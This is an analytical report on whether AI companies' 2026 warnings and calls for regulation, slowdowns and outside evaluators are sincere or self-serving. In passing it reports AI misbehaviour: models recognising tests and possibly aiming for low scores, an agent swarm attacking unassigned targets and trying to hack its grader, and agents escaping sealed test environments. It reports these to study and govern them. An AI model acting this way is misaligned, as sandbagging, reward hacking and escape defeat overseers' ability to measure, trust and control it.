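In its first group of recommendations, the committee proposes building an American alternative. An American open model would reduce dependence and win back customers, but it would not reduce misuse, because criminals could download it just as easily.

### The open-weight developers' case

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, describes Moonshot's own security argument, that open models help more organisations inspect and repair their software, including old systems that get little attention. The argument has some merit, since the Glasswing partners were mostly large companies. AISI's price figures also support it, because a hospital or a small town could afford to scan its software with an open model.

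In October Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking material from the training data. This looks costly, because it makes the product worse at something customers pay for. But Moonshot also had reasons to look careful. It was under American scrutiny and planning a stock market listing, and *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) describes the company as competing with OpenAI and Anthropic for coding and finance customers. A week before the launch, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) points out that nobody outside the company could check its figures until it published the weights, which it promised to do by 4 November. Testers with the weights can check the claim properly by retraining the model on hacking material and seeing how much of its hacking skill returns.

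Some Chinese commentators reject the security argument altogether. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) introduces a translated report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and describes its "security threats" as material for lobbying the American government to hold China back. The report notes that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 per cent on a test of practical virology, against an average of 22.6 per cent for humans. A better baseline is OpenAI's o3, an American model from the same year, which scored about 44 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's score is therefore a good reason to worry about AI and virology in general rather than about China in particular. DeepSeek's open weights do add some risk, because people can run the model without the monitoring that OpenAI can apply to o3 users.

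China's draft export ban is hard for the commentators to explain, because a government that wanted only to spread its models abroad would not propose limits on what those models can do.

### Recognised tests, old results and missing baselines

Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Tests of how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking are the most affected. Hacking tests are less affected, because the testers tell the model to attack, but they can understate its ability if the model or its developer aims for a low score. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run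 cleanly only when they detected an emissions test, and an AI developer facing limits on dangerous models would have a similar motive.

Results also go out of date within months. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened that to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster estimate too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026). Mythos was the first model to finish The Last Ones, but by the end of July four publicly released closed models and an open one had done so. The simulation can no longer rank the best models because they nearly always complete it, so AISI plans to add defenders. A six-month-old evaluation of a country's or company's models is best read as the least those models can do now.

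Loss of human control over AI is the hardest danger to measure because it has no baseline. Kapoor and colleagues' second step is to establish how much harm happens without the technology, and without AI this harm doesn't happen. Testers can check whether a model has the abilities it would need, such as breaking out of a sealed environment, copying itself or hiding what it is doing from a monitor. AISI's simulated attack is little evidence of whether a model would attack without instructions, since the testers gave the instructions. Such tests can't support either a low or a high estimate of the danger. The closest thing to a record is the 2026 incidents in which agents escaped their tests. Nobody can calculate a rate from those incidents unless the labs publish how many comparable runs ended without one.

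## AI companies that ask to be regulated or slowed

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies asked governments to help them slow down, citing the danger that humans could lose control of AI. Testers find this the hardest AI danger to measure, so most people could judge the request only by who was making it and what they stood to gain.

### The calls and the replies

Staff asked for this before their bosses did. In July, 1,171 employees of the leading labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research. They wrote that competition put pressure on every company not to slow down alone. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder.

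On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a thread on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a programmer's blog, reports that the thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as an earlier resignation from OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

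Three days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told *Fortune* that he favoured an industry-wide slowdown and hinted that rivals were already discussing one (Kahn). Dario Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with it the same day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*).

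President Trump rejected the calls and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy". On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies under antitrust law. The next day Trump said he would appoint an "AI czar" and set up a task force. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them got onto the internet.

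On 29 September AI executives signed an accord on the safety of advanced models with Trump, who had called the danger a hoax earlier that month. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' and the White House's measures as voluntary. Binding measures stalled because Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

### What Amodei proposed

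In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been improving "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

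The incident is a fact that investigators could examine, and the botnet is a forecast. His remedy depends on the forecast, and it has three parts:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. He said some of this would need government support.
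- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time well.

Altman welcomed a federal framework with "consistent" safety requirements. OpenAI had told the White House in 2025 that state AI laws could undermine national security, so "consistent" could mean a higher standard everywhere or an end to stricter state rules. Campaign groups asked the Senate for standards that the government would set and enforce, with states free to go further. A proposal's terms on state law are the first place to look when judging whether a company is asking for regulation or for relief from it.

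### The antitrust exemption and the lawsuit

Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking American antitrust law. Amodei therefore asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Officials would not have to take part in the talks. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators had tried to put one into the annual defence bill. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who was pressing for a vote on his and Democrat Richard Blumenthal's AI bill, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate this way. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the waiver request a ruse.

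Asking for an antitrust exemption is not suspicious in itself, because the law more or less requires it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering is dangerous. The Court refused to weigh the danger and held that an industry that thinks competition makes its work unsafe should take that argument to Congress, which can grant an exemption. An AI company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would have to do roughly what Amodei did.

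A 1969 case against American carmakers is the reason to be wary. The US Justice Department accused the companies of using their joint work on exhaust controls to delay installing the controls, and they settled without admitting it. They had a real public problem to address and a plausible reason to cooperate, but the government alleged that they had cooperated to do less. An exemption for AI talks would be safer if officials attended and the companies published what they agreed, so Amodei's suggestion that the government need not participate is the weakest part of his request.

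The subscribers argue that an understanding among the main rivals that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms paying customers. They say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, although they also allege that it began to take shape months earlier (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*). They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption.

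Praise from three executives for a rival's essay on the day it came out is weak evidence of an agreement, since each could have decided alone that the essay was right or that praising it looked good. The plaintiffs have better evidence from OpenAI, whose representatives told reporters that they had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing, according to ABC News. The plaintiffs will still have to show that customers lost something, by establishing what a subscription would have been worth without the talks.

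The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. He apparently accepts the companies' account of the danger and is suing over who gets to manage it. Lawyers in class actions usually take a share of any settlement, so he has a financial stake as well.

### Whether the rules would burden small rivals

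People who call the warnings an attempt at regulatory capture usually rely on four premises: the rules would cost small rivals more, established companies would write them, companies advertise their power by raising alarm, and the warnings came just as companies were preparing to sell shares.

The argument that regulation burdens small rivals more is sound where compliance has a fixed cost. A $10 million safety audit takes 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion and 20 per cent of the revenue of one earning $50 million. But the rules AI labs have supported mostly exempt small companies. *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) summarises Amodei's June 2026 proposal as applying only to models above a threshold of computing power. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations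 and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

SB 53 affects only companies that can afford very large training runs. An Nvidia H100 chip manages about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so reaching the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes roughly 56 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $110 million for a single training run. A start-up that adapts somebody else's model will never spend close to that much.

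The burden would fall on other large developers, especially those that publish their models. Under the June proposal, the government could block or recall a model that failed independent testing. A company that serves its model from its own computers can comply with a recall in an afternoon, but a company that has published the weights cannot, because nobody can take them back, even if the model is dangerous. The rule would suit Anthropic, which keeps its models private, and it also follows from this real difference in risk. Since the commercial and safety reasons support the same rule, the benefit to Anthropic doesn't show which one produced it.

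### Who lobbied for what

The record of 2025 and 2026 is a better guide than the September speeches because companies took positions on individual bills, sometimes on opposite sides.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban in a newspaper article, while many technology investors supported it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. That summer OpenAI urged California's governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed up to federal or European safety commitments. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million.

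Anthropic gave up little by supporting SB 53. It already published a safety plan, so the law mostly required its competitors to do the same. A company could want that out of concern for safety or for commercial advantage. In January 2026 Anthropic still said that transparency laws were the right place to start, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By June Amodei wanted mandatory testing by outsiders in four areas (hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), with government power to stop a release. That rule would be stricter, and Anthropic's own models would be among the first it covered.

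Anthropic has also resisted stricter bills. In 2024 it asked California to soften SB 1047, a tougher predecessor of SB 53. It then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. When New York's legislature passed its own safety bill in 2025, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that it was too broad and could endanger smaller companies. A company trying to burden small rivals with paperwork would have had no reason to make that complaint, although it may have been a convenient argument against a bill that would also have bound Anthropic.

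OpenAI has more often sought lighter rules than heavier ones, so it fits the story of regulatory capture less well than its critics suppose. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 worried that industry would get weak rules or none. The accord of 29 September is closer to that outcome than to a barrier against newcomers. The executives signed it with a president who opposed binding rules, in the month when his party's senators blocked two bills.

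### Alarm as advertising

A company that says its product might take over the internet is both frightening people and showing off. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026), a conservative commentary, asked who would benefit most from the rules Amodei proposed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised the same question from the other side of politics. He agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two straight quarters, and was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market ahead of its share sale.

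Some of the September statements make poor advertisements. A company trying to impress investors would not have its head of alignment research say publicly, shortly before a share sale, that the company lacked a plan for controlling such a model. Hubinger's reply to Coxon is therefore better evidence of what people inside Anthropic believe than most of Amodei's essay, whose leading example of danger was an accident at a rival. Amodei did add that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and said that every company should act as if the worst one had been its own.

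The share sales are a weaker explanation than they seem. Anthropic was close to one, but the day before Amodei's essay, Altman had told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, partly because of worries about the safety of the latest models. He also hinted that the business wasn't ready. Google has been listed since 2004. Coxon, not the companies, chose the week, and Kahn thinks the approaching share sales helped Coxon's posts spread. The companies then had to respond, and chose to agree with Coxon.

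Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested a financial motive for seeking a slowdown. Spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may not appeal to investors, and a slowdown gives companies a respectable way to spend less. This explanation is harder to rebut than the theory that warnings are advertising, because it doesn't require anyone to exaggerate the danger.

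### Warnings that came before the money

Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, when he worked at Google and had no company to promote. Evidently neither man invented the danger to sell shares in 2026. But they may well have founded or joined AI companies partly because they believed in the danger, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that it is real.

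AI companies that ask to be regulated or slowed have changed their advice more than their view of the danger. Amodei told a Senate committee in 2023 that AI needed regulation, and in January 2026 he published a 38-page essay warning of "real danger", which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed. But in 2023 he thought a slowdown was pointless. He wrote that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much, so extra time would not have helped them. He therefore began to favor a slowdown only when Anthropic took the lead.

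An innocent explanation for the timing is that the agents' attacks and the faster progress both happened in the summer of 2026. The July staff statement helps check this explanation, because it asked for much the same thing before the swarm incident became central to the argument, and most of its signers were in no position to write the rules.

Elon Musk's record shows that a history of warning about AI does not rule out a commercial motive. He had been calling AI an existential threat since 2014, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking every lab to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months. He had set up his own AI company that same month. A pause would have held back the leading labs while he hired, though he may also have believed everything in the letter.

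Coxon gave up his job to make his point, which shows that he meant it. But he accused his employers of acting irresponsibly, which doesn't support the rules they want. When Amodei replied, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", he gained some of Coxon's credibility without giving up much.

### What a slowdown would cost the leaders

Defenders of the companies often argue that the leader loses most from slowing down, which is true if it slows alone. Amodei proposed a coordinated strategy, which he wrote would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". By his own account, then, the leaders would lose little by slowing together.

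Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) states the obvious objection in its headline. The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone just loses its place to a less careful one. An example with invented numbers shows how much that answer settles. Suppose two labs each choose whether to race or slow down, with profits in billions of dollars. A worried lab subtracts the harm it expects from its profit. That harm is 6 if both labs race, 5 if only one does and 1 if neither does.

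| What the labs do | Profit to this lab | Profit minus expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 5 | −1 |
| This lab slows, the other races | 1 | −4 |
| This lab races, the other slows | 10 | 5 |
| Both slow | 8 | 7 |

If its rival races, a lab that cares only about profit does better by racing too (a payoff of 5 rather than 1), and so does the worried lab (−1 rather than −4). Both kinds of lab would rather slow together than race together. So either kind might refuse to slow alone while campaigning for a joint slowdown, and the September endorsements are almost no help in telling them apart.

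Once there is a deal, the profit-seeking lab gains by cheating, with a payoff of 10 instead of 8, while the worried lab loses by cheating, with a payoff of 5 instead of 7. The worried lab therefore has little to fear from inspectors in its offices, but the profit-seeker would want them to see as little as possible. This makes Anthropic's unconditional promise to admit evaluators more informative than its call for everyone to slow down.

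It is still not very strong evidence. No agreement is in force yet, so no one can be caught breaking one, and Amodei could expect Congress not to act soon. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance of legislation before the midterm elections almost nil. Karpf also objected to Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to bank supervisors, whom banks obey because a government can punish them. The evaluators would have no such power.

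### Acts that cost something

Anthropic once made a stronger commitment than any in the September essay, promising to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks. It removed that promise in February 2026, arguing in effect that stopping while competitors continued would make nobody safer. The table above suggests that a sincere company could reason this way. But such a promise is only useful if it binds a company when keeping it would hurt the company, and Anthropic dropped it before it could do so. Seven months later, its chief executive described the danger as more urgent than ever.

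OpenAI paused training for 11 days, and an earlier partial pause in August makes it harder to dismiss this as a one-off gesture. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) carried a headline on 26 September reporting that the company's agents had again escaped a secure test environment. A lab that cared nothing about human extinction might also halt training while it found out how that had happened, if only to avoid the next lawsuit. The pause involved some sacrifice, and it lasted about three per cent of the one extra year that Amodei thought would make a real difference. OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois told the Associated Press that the pause showed the company takes safety seriously, which is fair if safety means fixing known security failures.

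Anthropic lost more by refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government cancelled its contract, OpenAI took the contract up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it*, and Anthropic has spent most of the year in court. Few companies would do this for publicity. It shows that Anthropic will accept losses for some of its principles, though these concern how a customer uses Claude, not how fast Anthropic builds the next version.

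Investors are more likely to sue a company for false reassurance than for excessive gloom, so the specific statements in its securities filing deserve more attention than the general warnings of catastrophe.

In an amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had reached the point at which its own safety policy requires extra care over AI-accelerated research. It said it had based this decision on what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Amodei's essay had described the acceleration as already under way. Both accounts can be true, since the policy's threshold may require a bigger speed-up than he was describing, but someone who read only the filing would be less concerned than someone who had also read the essay.

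METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Amodei had named as his preferred partner, reviewed Anthropic's internal data. In early November it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speedup. It also concluded that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration. METR depends on Anthropic for access, so a finding that embarrasses the company is credible. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

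If METR is right, the essay that sounded like hype was more accurate than the company's formal documents. The theory that such warnings are advertising predicts the opposite. The pattern fits a company that speaks with alarm to the public and with more reserve to people who can sue or regulate it.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers complained that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited the promise the company had dropped in February. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, who has long campaigned for a pause.

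The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. They could agree because the statement was about Anthropic's conduct. A signer who thinks extinction is likely may object that Anthropic is reckless, while one who thinks extinction is a fantasy may object that it is hypocritical. The number of signatures is therefore not evidence for or against the danger, but it is some evidence that Anthropic's words and actions look inconsistent to people with little else in common.

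Some signers also gain from the accusation. Accelerationists would like Anthropic, the most prominent corporate advocate of regulation, to lose its reputation just before it sells shares, and a safety charity raises money by showing that AI companies cannot police themselves. Neither interest affects whether Anthropic kept its promise, which anybody can check by comparing the old policy with the new one.

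### People who gain from calm

Those who deny the danger have at least as much at stake and have spent more on politics. Leading the Future, a network of political funds that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with over $100 million in pledges. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill. Meta set up its own funds to support friendly state candidates. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want safeguards.

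Brockman's political donations are awkward for OpenAI. While Altman was asking for a federal safety framework, Brockman, the company's president, was a co-founder of Leading the Future, a fund that campaigned against people who write safety laws. He and his wife had also given $25 million to a fund that supports Trump. These donations may reflect his own opinions rather than OpenAI's, and Leading the Future says it wants one national standard instead of fifty state ones. But a large donation is better evidence of what someone wants than a post welcoming regulation, and Brockman's favoured light rules.

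Anthropic's donation similarly shows that the company wants the rules it asks for, but it cannot show whether the motive is safety or commercial advantage, because a company with either motive would donate to get those rules.

Huang's opposition to a slowdown is unsurprising, because he sells chips to AI labs and they would buy fewer if they trained less. As the earlier calculation showed, a statement is weak evidence when the speaker would make it whether or not it was true, so his reassurance should change a listener's mind very little. The same applies to investors in AI start-ups. David Sacks, who now co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, attributes the calls to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In November 2025 *The New York Times* counted 449 companies with ties to AI among the investments he still held while advising the president. He denied having a conflict of interest, and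 the White House had given him ethics waivers.

Trump's denial is the easiest to compare with his government's conduct. In June his Commerce Secretary considered two Anthropic models dangerous enough to bar all foreigners from access, including the company's own foreign staff. In September Trump called talk of AI's risks to humanity a hoax, and by the end of the month he had signed an accord on the safety of advanced models. The June order concerned foreign hackers, not human extinction, so it does not flatly contradict his denial. But the order and the accord are both hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings are simply made up.

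His best argument works against his conclusion. He asked why the companies would call for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he is right about the effect, the executives are speaking against their interests and deserve more belief. Critics who call the companies' requests regulatory capture have to assume that the companies expect to profit. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, avoided the problem by faulting both sides. He thought Trump was a fool for wanting no regulation, but he did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

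Some sceptics have nothing to sell. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, and that society can manage it with ordinary institutions. Some of their expectations about the pace of progress look less likely to be right after 2026. In July, the labs' own staff disputed the paper's claim that institutions have time to adapt. That claim will be easier to test than anybody's motives, since the companies say they are measuring the speed-up every month.

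## Procedures for officials and researchers who must decide

Officials usually have to decide before anyone has finished measuring, so they need a way to act on a claim they only half believe. Decision theory supplies a simple rule. Take the measure if

p × s × L > C,

where p is the chance that the danger is real, s is the share of the loss that the measure would prevent, L is the loss, and C is what the measure costs.

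In the earlier example, an official heard a security firm warn that a model could help amateurs break into hospital networks. The warning raised her estimate of the chance from 10 to 13 per cent, after she discounted it for the firm's stake. If the break-ins would cost $100 million, and a testing rule would prevent half of that damage and cost $5 million, the rule's expected benefit is 0.13 × 0.5 × 100, or $6.5 million. She should therefore adopt it even though the firm is probably wrong. At 10 per cent the benefit would only have equalled the cost, so a weak warning from a firm with a stake in the outcome was enough to justify the rule.

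Then an economist points out that the rule would drive small developers out of the market, and that weaker competition would cost customers another $3 million. That raises the cost to $8 million, which exceeds the benefit, so she should not adopt the rule, even though the danger is as likely as before. The sponsor's gain from weaker competition affects the decision because other people pay for it.

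She can also calculate the lowest chance of danger at which the measure is worthwhile, C/(sL). This was 10 per cent before the economist spoke and is 16 per cent now. She then only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 16 per cent, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

### When the loss is enormous

The rule works well for decisions about hospitals but badly for extinction risks. Suppose a speaker convinces an official that the loss would be $8 trillion. If the chance is one in 50,000, a measure that prevents half the loss is worth $80 million. If it is one in 50 million, the same measure is worth $80,000. Nobody can tell those two chances apart, so the answer depends on a guess. A speaker who wants a measure can also justify nearly any cost by describing a larger disaster.

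The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that climate change has this problem. If the evidence cannot rule out catastrophic warming firmly enough, the expected loss has no upper limit, and the cost of prevention stops mattering. William Nordhaus replied that this follows only under rather special assumptions about how quickly the probabilities shrink and how much people would pay to avoid catastrophe.

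A measure can also increase the risk it is meant to reduce, which makes s negative. A slowdown at American labs might let a less careful lab take the lead. The same enormous loss then counts both for and against the measure, so the decision depends on whether the measure helps at all, and arguing about p is mostly a distraction.

Comparing measures with one another is safer, because the probability p and the loss L are the same for all of them and cancel out. A measure that prevents a third of the loss for $2 million is a better place to start than one that prevents half of it for $8 million, however likely the danger is.

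### Disclosure and opposed witnesses

Officials have several procedures for getting honest inputs for the arithmetic, and the most common is disclosure. The US House of Representatives requires outside witnesses to declare federal contracts and foreign government payments related to the subject of a hearing, but it does not require them to disclose shares in a company that the hearing affects.

Disclosure can also backfire. In 2005 the psychologists Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average, and advisers paid for high estimates suggested about $20. When advisers paid for high estimates had to disclose how they were paid, they suggested about $24, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised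 did not discount the advice enough to offset the increase. An official who reads a disclosure should therefore work out how much to discount the claim, because by instinct she will probably discount it too little.

Hearing both sides works best on facts that somebody can check, and the exemption process for Trump's steel tariffs was a test of this. A company could ask for an exemption for a product that American mills did not make in sufficient quantity or quality, and the mills could object. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Commerce Department had approved about two-thirds of requests, mostly those that no mill had opposed, and had missed its own deadlines on about three-quarters. The department's inspector general had already warned that officials were talking to interested parties without keeping records. Commerce heard both sides but had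 too few people to find out which was right, so an objection often worked as a veto. Trump ended the exemptions in February 2025.

### Cleared outsiders and expiry dates

When the evidence is secret, officials can show it to outsiders with security clearances, as they did for the 1996 encryption study. This method gave a clearer result after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Officials defended the programme as a protection against terrorism. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog whose members could read the classified files, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

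The weakness of such bodies is that the government they check can disable them. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

An expiry date helped turn the board's finding into law. Congress put a time limit on 16 of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. When the limit arrived, Congress made 14 of them permanent, so an expiry date alone does little. But it only extended Section 215, the legal basis for the phone programme. A later deadline, in June 2015, forced a vote while the board's findings were recent, and Congress ended the bulk collection. In 2020 it let the section lapse.

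The two procedures worked together because an independent party had produced new evidence before the vote. The 18-month ban on selling China the best chips would benefit from similar evidence, such as a published estimate of how much it had slowed Chinese labs.

### Published criteria

A published threshold lets outsiders argue about whether someone has crossed it. Anthropic's safety policy has one for AI that speeds up the company's own research. In its public August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a confidential version, Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read that version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

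In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR could dispute something specific only because Anthropic had published its policy.

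Companies can also aim just below a published limit. Nvidia designed chips to fit just under the American export limits, and a speed-up of 1.97 would fall just under a limit of 2. A classified threshold, like the one in the June 2026 executive order, avoids this problem but is hard to challenge. Publishing the limit and reviewing it frequently seems the less bad option.

### Taking away the sponsor's gain

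Officials can also redesign a measure so that the people who lobbied for it do not profit from it. A 1934 law limited profits on American warships and naval aircraft to 10 per cent, partly because the public suspected that arms makers had profited from the First World War. In 1940, when the country needed aircraft quickly, manufacturers held off signing contracts until Congress suspended the limits and let them write off new factories within five years. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, concluded that in a capitalist country "you have got to let business make money out of the process". Congress taxed excess profits instead, as it later taxed windfall profits from restricted CFC supplies.

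Taxing the gain also gives the government a stake in it. Washington's share of Nvidia's revenue from China took some of the company's profit, but it gave the Treasury a reason to want more sales.

For AI rules, removing the burden on rivals is often cheaper. If the official paid $1 million for small developers' tests, and that kept them in the market, the testing rule would cost $6 million in total and be worth adopting again.

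### Who pays the evaluators

Unlike a hearing, independent evaluators can check a company's claims continuously. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among evaluators' needs, and says they should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

METR relies on donations. It refuses money from AI companies and from employees of the leading ones, but accepts free use of the companies' models. According to its *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Apollo Research, another evaluator, asks the companies to pay a fair market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out pay that depends on the result, as well as grants or investments from the companies Apollo tests, and requires the recusal of staff with a financial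 interest in one.

Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. When Anthropic announced this, it said pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports that view. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of nearly 500 plants. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and remeasured some of the pollution to check their work. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit, and their factories polluted less. Because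 the experiment changed several things together, we cannot tell how much the pooled money mattered by itself. Rechecking an auditor's work is also easier for smoke than for AI.

Donations solve the payment problem, but the company still decides whom to let in.

### What evaluators see and who cuts their reports

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

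METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could remove anything not already public, but METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where a redaction mattered to them. METR recorded Anthropic's stated reason, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", but did not endorse it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

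Anthropic's reason for the redactions is both a safety reason and a commercial one. A company worried about an AI race and a company worried about its rivals would redact the same pages, so the redactions are no evidence of which worry led to them. METR has not always objected to redactions. It reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and judged the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025).

| Arrangement | What evaluators could see | What the company could do |
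|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's report on misaligned models, October 2026 | The company's internal version of the report | Veto the review or redact any part |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Redact any non-public information |
| Six METR staff placed inside Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Roughly what an employee sees | Require narrow redactions, with no veto |
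| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | What each agreement covers | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

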